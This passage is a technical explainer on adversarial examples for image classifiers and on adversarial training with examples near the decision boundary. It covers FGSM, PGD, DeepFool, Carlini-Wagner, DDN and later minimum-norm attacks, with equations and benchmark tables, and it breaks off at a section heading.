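# Adversarial training with examples near the decision boundary

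## What are adversarial examples, and how does fixed-budget training defend against them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that an otherwise accurate machine-learning classifier gives the wrong answer. Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by adding such examples to its training data with their correct labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and constructed one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

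Standard adversarial training alters every input by up to the same maximum amount. A smaller family of methods instead trains on altered inputs close to the point where the classifier's answer changes. Most of the experiments use two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, with nearly every pixel either ink or blank. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including bird and deer.

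### Logits, boundaries and margins

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$ and returns one score, or logit, for each class. Write $f_\theta^j(x)$ for the logit of class $j$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. Training also needs a measure of how wrong the answer is, and the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss,

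$$L(\theta,x,y)=\log\sum_j \exp f_\theta^j(x)\;-\;f_\theta^y(x),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the correct logit stands far above the rest, and it grows without limit as the correct logit falls behind. Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a small step downhill. One can just as well hold the weights still and take the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the image so as to make the loss go up. Nearly all the attacks discussed here rely on that.

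The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top answer changes from one class to another, so that two logits tie for first place. The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, write it as

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min_\delta \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{j\neq y} f_\theta^j(x+\delta)-f_\theta^y(x+\delta)\ge 0,$$

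where $\delta$ is the alteration, one number per pixel, and $\|\delta\|$ is its size. The subscript $\theta$ matters: a margin belongs to an image and a particular set of weights together, and it moves whenever the weights do.

Adversarial examples can be pictured with blue dots on the left of a sheet of paper, red dots on the right, and a straight line between them. Each dot is an image and the line is the decision boundary. Every dot lies on its own side, so the classifier makes no mistakes. A square of the same size around each dot marks everything an attacker could turn that image into. Some squares near the line extend across it, and the parts on the other side are adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar drawing to show that a defence must separate the squares and not just the dots. That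 can require a much more crooked line.

### Measuring an alteration

The squares in that picture come from one particular way of measuring size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, and would give circles. A budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest alteration allowed in whichever norm one has chosen. For an image with $n$ pixel values the two norms constrain each other only loosely:

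$$\|\delta\|_\infty\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

MNIST images have 784 pixels, with values between 0 and 1. The usual L-infinity budget is 0.3, so an attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.3 makes a change of L2 length $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) compared MNIST defences at an L2 budget of only 1.5. That is enough to turn two pixels from blank to ink (length about 1.41), which is an L-infinity change of 1, far above the 0.3 limit. Spread evenly over the image, the same budget allows a change of only about 0.05 per pixel. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so robustness within one budget doesn't guarantee robustness within the other, and a value of $\varepsilon$ means little unless the norm is also given.

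It may seem odd that a tiny change to each pixel does any harm at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the attacker moves each of $n$ pixels by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. The L-infinity size of the alteration is still $\varepsilon$ however many pixels there are, but its effect grows with their number. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, a linear model with a 1.6% error rate went to 99% errors at a budget of 0.25. (Random noise of the same size does much less, because its effects on the score mostly cancel.)

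Neither norm is a good measure of what a person would notice, as Rony and colleagues admit for L2. Researchers use them because they are easy to compute and differentiate.

### The white-box attacker's two problems

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the perturbation allowed. In the white-box threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its architecture and trained weights, and so can compute any gradient. In a black-box setting, the attacker has only partial information and might, for instance, build adversarial examples on a similar network and hope that they also fool the target. White-box attacks are the harder test, and a defence that works only while its weights stay secret has a weaker claim to being robust.

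A white-box attacker can set out to solve either of two problems. In the fixed-budget problem the attacker raises the loss as far as possible without exceeding $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;\;0\le x+\delta\le 1.$$

In the minimum-norm problem there is no budget, and the attacker looks for the smallest alteration that causes an error:

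$$\min_\delta\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\arg\max_j f_\theta^j(x+\delta)\neq y,\;\;0\le x+\delta\le 1.$$

The last condition in each problem keeps the result a valid image. The margin is the size of the smallest successful alteration that leaves a valid image. No attack can succeed if the budget is below the margin, but some alteration succeeds once the budget exceeds it. An attacker who maximises the loss typically uses the whole budget and, when it exceeds the margin, ends up well inside the wrong class, whereas the minimum-norm solution lies right at the boundary.

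Rony and colleagues point out that the fixed-budget problem is easier than the minimum-norm problem. Its constraints apply only to the alteration $\delta$, so if a step makes $\delta$ too big, the attack can shrink it and continue. The minimum-norm problem constrains the network's output, and no simple operation takes an arbitrary image to the nearest one that the network gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues had posed their original attack as a minimum-norm problem in L2, aimed at a chosen wrong class, and their method was too slow for routine use in training. Adversarial training therefore developed mainly around the fixed-budget problem, though Rony's group later built a fast minimum-norm attack, DDN, for use in training.

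### Why one gradient step was not enough

Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical with the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which spends the whole L-infinity budget in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports training an MNIST network on an equal mixture of the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions. Its error rate on FGSM examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Networks trained on two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size did about as badly as the undefended one, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, so the improvement came from the direction of the FGSM perturbations.

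The problem with this test is that it used the same one-step attack as the training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, using examples from a close relative of FGSM. Against that same attack, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the network's accuracy was 74.5%, only about three points lower than on clean images. But the training barely helped against an attack that took many small steps within the same budget. The network's accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

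*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains what goes wrong. The loss on one-step examples can be low because no harmful alteration exists within the budget, as intended, or because the loss surface curves so sharply near the image that a single gradient is a poor guide to harmful alterations. Training on one-step examples doesn't distinguish between these cases, and for a flexible enough network both are optimal solutions. The paper reports signs of the second case in the ImageNet network from Kurakin's group. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step alterations, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, averaged 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was also substantially more vulnerable to a one-step attack that took a small random step away from the image before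 computing the gradient.

Kurakin and colleagues found a second failure, in which a network trained on FGSM examples could be more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and changes the image in a very predictable way, so a network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their output varies more.

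### PGD training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues started from the goal and not from a particular attack. They wrote adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

with the average taken over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is exactly the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimisation then picks the weights for which the worst attack does the least damage. If the inner problem were solved exactly and the resulting loss were tiny for every image, no alteration within the budget could fool the classifier.

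In practice one solves the inner problem approximately, by projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack begins at a random point within the budget and then repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

which is FGSM with a small step size $\alpha$ followed by a projection $\Pi$. The projection returns any image that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For L-infinity this just means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, and then to the valid range. For an L2 budget, one would shrink an alteration that is too long until its length is $\varepsilon$, and would normally step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and not along its sign. Mądry's group used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, and 7 steps of 2 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 out of 255. In both cases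 the steps add up to more than the budget, so the projection really is needed.

The outer step is ordinary training on altered data. It takes the final image from the inner loop, keeps the correct label, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights to reduce the loss. For the next batch, the inner loop runs a new attack on the updated network. With 7 inner steps, each weight update requires about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

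The method ignores the fact that the worst alteration itself depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is legitimate. Neural networks with the usual components don't meet those conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima anyway, so the case for the method is largely empirical. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different alterations but with very similar losses, which suggests that gradient-based attacks will rarely find anything much worse. There could still be isolated worse points that these attacks don't reach.

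Network size also mattered. Small networks trained with PGD gave the same answer for every image, even when ordinary training made them accurate. This may help explain why Kurakin and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from training on iterative examples. They suspected that much larger models might be necessary.

With large enough networks, the gains were substantial. The MNIST network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack in the tests. The CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% and 45.8%. An undefended CIFAR-10 network in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) fell from 94.21% to zero under a 100-step PGD attack with the same budget. The robustness also held up fairly well against later attacks. The attack in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) took first place on the Mądry group's public white-box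 leaderboards, but the group's MNIST model still scored 88.79% against it and the CIFAR-10 model 44.71%. Even so, the CIFAR-10 model was far from secure, since it got more than half of its test images wrong under attack.

### One budget, many margins

In the picture of dots and squares, the squares are all the same size, but the dots lie at different distances from the line. The developer picks $\varepsilon$ before training starts, and PGD training uses that value for every image. Ding and colleagues call this choice generally arbitrary. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the model isn't robust enough, and if it is too large, the model becomes less accurate. Some images are inherently more ambiguous than others, so one value is unlikely to be best for all of them.

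Balaji and colleagues use two CIFAR-10 images to illustrate the problem with a fixed budget. The first is a bird, but some images within a budget of 8 around it look like deer, so a classifier that answered "bird" throughout that region would get those deer wrong. The second is a deer that can be changed by well over 8 and still plainly look like a deer, but training at 8 doesn't include those larger changes. They hypothesize that overlaps like the one around the bird cause much of the accuracy loss on clean images from PGD training, which lowered one of their networks' accuracy from 94.21% to 83.20%, but two images can't show how common such overlaps are.

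Varying the budget at random doesn't solve this problem, because a random draw ignores how near each image is to the boundary. Kurakin and colleagues drew a new budget between 0 and 16 for each training example because they had found that one-step training at a fixed $\varepsilon$ gave robustness only at that value. PGD training is less brittle. The models of Mądry and colleagues did at least as well at budgets below the training value as at the value itself, though accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply at budgets slightly above it. Measuring every margin once isn't enough either, because the margins change with each update of the weights. The direct remedy is to estimate them again throughout training, which requires solving the slow minimum-norm problem at least roughly each time.

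## How is an example near the boundary found quickly enough for training?

The constraint in the minimum-norm problem is on the network's answer, so an attack can't enforce it with a projection like the one in PGD and has to search. Running the network shows whether a given image is misclassified, and the gradient shows which way the logits change nearby, but neither locates the nearest misclassified image. The misclassified images may also form several separate regions, so a search that follows gradients can end in one that isn't the closest.

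Fast methods therefore return an estimate of the margin that may be too large but never too small. A misclassified image at distance 1.4 proves that the margin is at most 1.4, but there may be another at 1.2. When two attacks run on the same images, the one that finds smaller alterations is more accurate. The number of gradient computations is a fair measure of running time, since they take up most of it.

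### DeepFool's linear approximation

For a linear classifier there is an exact answer. Take two classes and a score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ whose sign decides between them. The boundary is flat, and the shortest way to it from an image $x_0$ runs at right angles:

$$r=-\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w .$$

The length of this alteration is $|f(x_0)|/\|w\|_2$, so an image with a score of 3, under weights of length 2, lies 1.5 from the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the same formula to neural networks. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, using the gradient as $w$, and moves the image to the nearest point where that approximation equals zero. It repeats this from the new point until the network's classification changes.

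With more than two classes, there is one approximate boundary for each wrong class $k$. For each of these classes, DeepFool computes the gap $f'_k$ between its logit and the original class's, and the difference $w'_k$ between the gradients of those logits. It then steps towards the class with the smallest $|f'_k|/\|w'_k\|_2$. This takes a gradient for every class at every step, which is manageable for ten classes but slow for the thousand in ImageNet. Since the steps often end on the boundary, the attack multiplies the total alteration by 1.02 at the end to cross it. The method extends to other norms. For L-infinity, each step changes every pixel by the same amount, $|f'_k|/\|w'_k\|_1$, where the denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient differences.

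On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while the method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50. DeepFool's changes to the images were also slightly smaller, averaging 2.3% of the image's L2 length compared with 2.4%. FGSM took only 0.18 seconds, but its changes averaged 12%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their algorithm is greedy and may not find the smallest change. It stops at the first misclassified image it reaches and doesn't search for a closer one.

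### The Carlini-Wagner penalty

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, took the slower and more careful route of turning the constraint into a cost. In its untargeted form, where any wrong class will do, their L2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(f_\theta^y(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq y}f_\theta^j(x+\delta),\;0\Big).$$

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. The second is positive while the network still classifies the image correctly and zero once it misclassifies it, and the constant $c$ sets their relative weight. The attack writes each altered pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i+1)$ and searches over $w_i$, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever value $w_i$ takes.

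Szegedy and colleagues had also used a penalty, with cross-entropy as the second term. Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices for that term and found that cross-entropy was the worst, by a factor of three in quality compared with the best. Its gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the search moves straight toward a wrong answer and does little to keep the distance small. The difference between logits changes much more evenly along the way.

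Even with the better term, the attack depends heavily on $c$. In their MNIST tests, it rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded but made larger alterations. They therefore chose $c$ by binary search, and for their comparison they ran 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each.

The best constant varies too much to find once and reuse. Rony and colleagues plotted the best constant that the search found for different MNIST images, and the values ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than undefended ones, so the right constant for an image probably also shifts during adversarial training. Searching again each time would be too slow, because the full attack took Rony and colleagues 1,793 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a small network. At that rate, a single pass through the 50,000 training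 images would take about 25 hours.

### DDN, line by line

DDN replaces the penalty with a separate perturbation norm $\varepsilon_k$ for each image, which it adjusts after each prediction by the network. The search starts at the clean image, $\tilde x_0=x$, with $\varepsilon_0=1$. Iteration $k$ then does the following.

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point, $g=\nabla_x L(\theta,\tilde x_{k-1},y)$, and rescale it to a chosen length $\alpha$.
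2. Add it to the current alteration: $\delta_k=(\tilde x_{k-1}-x)+g$.
3. Set the new norm. If $\tilde x_{k-1}$ is adversarial, $\varepsilon_k=(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1}$. If it isn't, $\varepsilon_k=(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1}$.
4. Project onto the sphere of that radius around the original image: $\tilde x_k=x+\varepsilon_k\,\delta_k/\|\delta_k\|_2$.
5. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1, and round it to one of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store.

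After the last iteration, the attack returns the closest misclassified image it found. The step length $\alpha$ starts at 1 and falls gradually to 0.01.

Line 1 avoids the problem that cross-entropy caused in the penalty method, because the rescaling keeps only the gradient's direction. In line 4, DDN always stretches or shrinks the alteration to exactly $\varepsilon_k$, whereas the projection in PGD leaves an alteration unchanged if it is already within the budget. DDN thus sets the alteration's direction from the gradient and sets its size separately, using a yes-or-no check of the network's answer.

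To see how the norm changes, suppose that $\gamma=0.05$, the boundary lies 1.12 from the image in every direction the search takes, and clipping and rounding change nothing.

| Step | Current point adversarial? | New norm | Network's answer at the new point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No (clean image) | 1 × 1.05 = 1.0500 | Right |
| 2 | No | 1.0500 × 1.05 = 1.1025 | Right |
| 3 | No | 1.1025 × 1.05 = 1.1576 | Wrong |
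| 4 | Yes | 1.1576 × 0.95 = 1.0997 | Right |
| 5 | No | 1.0997 × 1.05 = 1.1547 | Wrong |

A step down followed by a step up multiplies the norm by $0.95\times1.05=0.9975$, or $1-\gamma^2$ in general, so the misclassified point moves inwards by a quarter of a percent every two steps. By step 29, this gives a misclassified point at 1.1206, within 0.1% of the boundary. In a real run the direction also changes, because the gradient steps move the point around the sphere towards higher loss. Once the sphere only just touches the boundary, the gradient points the same way as the alteration, so the direction stops changing and only the norm keeps oscillating.

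The value 0.05 comes from the way computers store images. The smallest possible change moves one pixel value by one level out of 255, which has an L2 norm of 1/255. Since the attack rounds to the nearest level, any single-pixel change below 1.5/255 comes down to that minimum. For $K$ steps to be able to shrink the norm that far, one needs

$$\varepsilon_0(1-\gamma)^K<\frac{1.5}{255}\approx0.00588,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma>1-\Big(\frac{0.00588}{\varepsilon_0}\Big)^{1/K}.$$

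With $\varepsilon_0=1$ and $K=100$ this gives $\gamma$ of about 0.0501, which Rony and colleagues round to 0.05. The rounded value falls just short, because $0.95^{100}$ is 0.0059 and the first step always increases the norm, since the clean image isn't adversarial. Three more steps would make up the difference. The calculation concerns only the norm, so it doesn't guarantee that the gradient will have led the search to the right pixel.

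### How close DDN gets, and at what cost

Rony and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were small and had the same design as Carlini and Wagner's, and the ImageNet network was Inception V3. None of them was adversarially trained. In the table, the full Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the constant in 9 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each, and the short one runs 100 steps with a fixed constant. The mean L2 norm includes only successful attacks.

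| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 | Gradients per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, full | 100% | 1.396 | 54,007 | 857 s |
| | Carlini-Wagner, short | 99.4% | 1.592 | 100 | 1.7 s |
| | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 98 | – |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.456 | 100 | 1.5 s |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 1.424 | 1,000 | 14.9 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, full | 100% | 0.154 | 36,009 | 1,793 s |
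| | Carlini-Wagner, short | 99.8% | 0.173 | 91 | 4.6 s |
| | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 25 | – |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.150 | 100 | 4.7 s |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.148 | 1,000 | 47.6 s |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, full | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35.5 h |
| | Carlini-Wagner, short | 100% | 0.986 | 48 | 287 s |
| | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 41 | – |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.383 | 100 | 594 s |
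| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.362 | 1,000 | 5,934 s |

(DeepFool has no times because the available version handled one image at a time on an ordinary processor.)

On MNIST, DDN's alterations are still longer than those of the full Carlini-Wagner attack, by 4% after 100 steps and 2% after 1,000. Carlini-Wagner's alterations are also slightly shorter on CIFAR-10 when the attacker aims at a particular wrong class, with a mean length of 0.280 against 0.293 for DDN at 100 steps. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests, DDN found shorter alterations than Carlini-Wagner with between 1/400 and 1/200 of the gradient computations.

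With the same amount of computation, about 100 steps, the Carlini-Wagner attack did worse than DDN on every dataset, and on ImageNet its alterations were two and a half times as long as DDN's. DDN had no advantage in tuning, because the researchers picked the best learning rate and constant for the short Carlini-Wagner attack on each dataset but kept DDN's settings the same throughout. *Supplementary material for Decoupling Direction and Norm* lists constants for the Carlini-Wagner attack ranging from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 10 in one of the ImageNet settings.

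DeepFool is harder to rank. It failed on a quarter of the MNIST images, and its average there excludes those failures. On ImageNet, its median alteration was 0.266, shorter than DDN's 0.319 after 1,000 steps, even counting failed attacks as very long alterations. DeepFool's handful of linear steps worked very well on most of the ImageNet photographs but badly on a few.

DDN computes 100 gradients per image instead of 36,009, which cuts a pass through the CIFAR-10 training images from 25 hours to about 4 minutes on the small network. This makes training on boundary examples feasible, but it still takes about 14 times as many gradient computations as the 7 steps per image that Mądry and colleagues used in PGD training on the same dataset.

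### PGD followed by bisection

MMA training needs an estimate of each image's margin, which Ding and colleagues get by adding a second stage to the ordinary PGD attack. They run PGD at some initial budget to obtain an alteration $\delta_1$, then search only along its direction, $\delta_1/\|\delta_1\|$, for the point where the network's answer changes. If PGD has fooled the network, that point lies between the clean image and $x+\delta_1$. If it hasn't, they search further out, at lengths between $\|\delta_1\|$ and a preset maximum. They search by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the interval and keeping the half that contains that point.

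This second stage takes little compute. Ten halvings narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its length, and each requires computing only the network's output, not a gradient. The method also works in any norm for which PGD does, including the L-infinity norm used in most PGD training, whereas DDN is an L2 attack.

The bisection can't correct a bad direction. PGD looks for the highest loss at the initial budget, which may not lie in the direction of the nearest boundary. Suppose the boundary is 1.0 away in one direction and 1.3 away in another, but the loss at distance 2 is higher in the second. PGD with a budget of 2 will tend to go in the second direction, and the bisection will then give a margin of 1.3. The error should be smaller when the initial budget is close to the true margin. Ding and colleagues also bisect a smoothed version of the gap between logits, which adds a smaller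 error because it reaches zero slightly before the real boundary. They treat the search as replaceable and name DDN as one alternative.

### Later minimum-norm attacks

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended DDN's idea beyond L2. Their attack, FMN, works in L2, L-infinity, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L0 (the number of changed values). The main obstacle was that DDN always rescales the alteration to the current norm. This hampers the search for a good direction in other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. FMN pulls an alteration back only when it exceeds the limit.

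It also sets the limit differently. Until it has found an adversarial example, it uses DeepFool's linear estimate of the distance still to go:

$$\varepsilon_k=\|\delta_{k-1}\|_p+\frac{\text{logit gap}}{\|\nabla\,\text{logit gap}\|_q},$$

where the gap is the correct logit minus the best wrong one, and $q$ is the norm paired with $p$ (L2 with itself, L1 with L-infinity). No starting norm is needed. After the first success the limit goes up and down by a factor $\gamma$, as in DDN, except that $\gamma$ shrinks over the run and the limit never exceeds the best norm found so far when the attack reduces it. The search can also start from an image of another class, after ten rounds of binary search have brought that image close to the boundary.

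In L2, FMN improves only modestly on DDN. With settings tuned for each image, both attacks found a median alteration of 0.91 on the CIFAR-10 network that Rony's group had trained with DDN examples. With a single setting for all images, FMN found a smaller median alteration on the MNIST network from Mądry's group (1.42 against 2.01), and DDN found a smaller one on an undefended network (1.47 against 1.61). DDN was also slightly faster per query (one run of the network). FMN's main contribution is in the other norms. In L-infinity, on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, it took 25 milliseconds per query. The FAB and Brendel-Bethge attacks, which solve a small optimisation problem at every step, took 85 and 61 milliseconds, and with a single setting for all images they found slightly larger alterations than FMN.

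In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested whether DeepFool's linear method finds the nearest point on the boundary. An alteration that reaches the nearest point meets the boundary at a right angle, and shortening it even slightly restores the correct answer. DeepFool's alterations met neither condition. On a CIFAR-10 network, they could typically be shortened by about a tenth before they stopped working. The cosine of the angle between the alteration and the perpendicular to the boundary, which should be 1, averaged 0.14 on one CIFAR-10 network and 0.21 on another.

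Their correction adds one projection. Run DeepFool until it reaches a misclassified image $\tilde x$, compute there the gradient $w$ of the gap between the new class's logit and the original one, and keep only the part of the alteration that lies along $w$:

$$x\leftarrow x_0+\frac{(\tilde x-x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w .$$

If the resulting image is classified correctly again, the attack repeats DeepFool and the projection from there until a projected image is still misclassified. The projection shortens and straightens the alteration, and the cosines on the same two networks rose to 0.72 and 0.80. Repeated projection worked less well on another CIFAR-10 network, where one linear step followed by three projections gave a median length of 0.14, hardly below DeepFool's 0.15, while running DeepFool to the boundary before each single projection gave 0.10. The group guesses that repeated projections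 undo the progress made by the linear steps.

The table gives their L2 comparison on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and two versions of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. ALMA is an attack that, like Carlini and Wagner's, trades off distance against misclassification.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: median L2 (gradients) | ImageNet, ordinary: median L2 (gradients) | ImageNet, adversarially trained: median L2 (gradients) |
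|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

SuperDeepFool finds the shortest alterations in all three columns, though often by only a hundredth or two. Its advantage in speed is much larger. On a robust MNIST network, however, ALMA found shorter alterations, with a median of 1.26 after 1,000 gradients, compared with SuperDeepFool's 1.37 after 52. FMN's median was also lower, at 1.34, but it failed on about a tenth of the images. The group developed and tested SuperDeepFool mainly in L2, and left a thorough evaluation in L-infinity to later work.

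The most recent addition does the reverse, turning a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one. It builds on Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is part of AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for comparing defences. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) gave Auto-PGD a separate radius for each image and called the result APGD-min. The attack starts from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the best alteration so far, and after a failure it expands the radius. At set checkpoints it may halve its step size and restart from the best example found. It works with the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

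Their study also suggests how far a single attack may be from the true margin. They used a greedy procedure to choose, from seven minimum-norm attacks, the combination that found the shortest alterations for a given number of network passes. In L2, it combined APGD-min with ALMA and another method, with several restarts and target classes. It didn't choose DDN at any of the three limits on passes, because DDN added too little to what the others found. The seven attacks didn't include SuperDeepFool, so the study doesn't compare the two newest attacks. The chosen combinations use 4,000 to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, which is practical for a final evaluation of a finished network but far too slow for training.

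### Does adversarial training make the search easier?

An attack used in training has to work on a network that is becoming more robust. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, found that greater robustness can speed up the search. They ran DeepFool on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The robust network needed much larger alterations, with an L2 norm of 3.618 against 0.209, but DeepFool found them in a median of 2 iterations instead of 4, and in at most 4 instead of 15. They argue that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary and makes the logits change more linearly, so DeepFool's linear approximation stays accurate over a longer distance.

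DeepFool stops when the answer changes, however, so a low iteration count shows that it crossed the boundary quickly, not that it crossed at the nearest point. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50, DeepFool's median alteration was 1.36, although a median of 0.80 was possible. They also didn't find the speed-up. DeepFool used 34 gradients on the robust network and 23 on the ordinary one, and SuperDeepFool used 49 and 37. Their robust network may have been considerably less robust than the one Rahmati's group attacked, since DeepFool's alterations grew about fourfold between the ordinary and robust versions, compared with seventeenfold for Rahmati's group.

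On MNIST, the search can become much harder when the network has been adversarially trained. Pintor and colleagues counted how many queries each attack needed to come within 10% of its own result after 1,000 queries. In L2, DDN needed 12 on an undefended network and 136 on one that Mądry's group had trained against L-infinity attacks, while FMN needed 16 and 94. They suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images slow the search. DeepFool did even worse on the network from Mądry's group, where its alterations averaged 4.96, against 1.84 for DDN, in tests by Rony and colleagues. But on the MNIST network trained with DDN examples, DDN needed only 15 queries, close to the 12 it needed on the undefended network.

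## How does a training step on boundary examples differ from a fixed-budget step?

DDN training keeps the outer loop of PGD training and changes the attack inside it. It updates the weights once for each batch of images, as follows.

1. Run the DDN attack for 100 steps on the current network, and take the closest misclassified version of each image that the attack finds. Call the alteration $\delta$.
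2. If $\delta$ is longer than a preset cap $\varepsilon$, shrink it to length $\varepsilon$.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and move the weights to reduce it.

The second step is a projection into a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original image, so the loss is

$$L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\quad\text{with}\quad\tilde x=x+\min\Big(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big)\,\delta .$$

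Like PGD training, DDN training doesn't include the unaltered images separately in the loss, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues used an equal mixture of clean and altered images. Rony and Hafemann point out in *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the notes to their competition code, that the procedure doesn't change the network's design or its running time after training.

DDN training caps how far an image can be moved, as PGD training does with its budget. PGD typically moves every image by the full budget, whereas DDN moves an image only as far as the decision boundary, so the cap matters only when the boundary lies beyond it.

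### Schedules and cost

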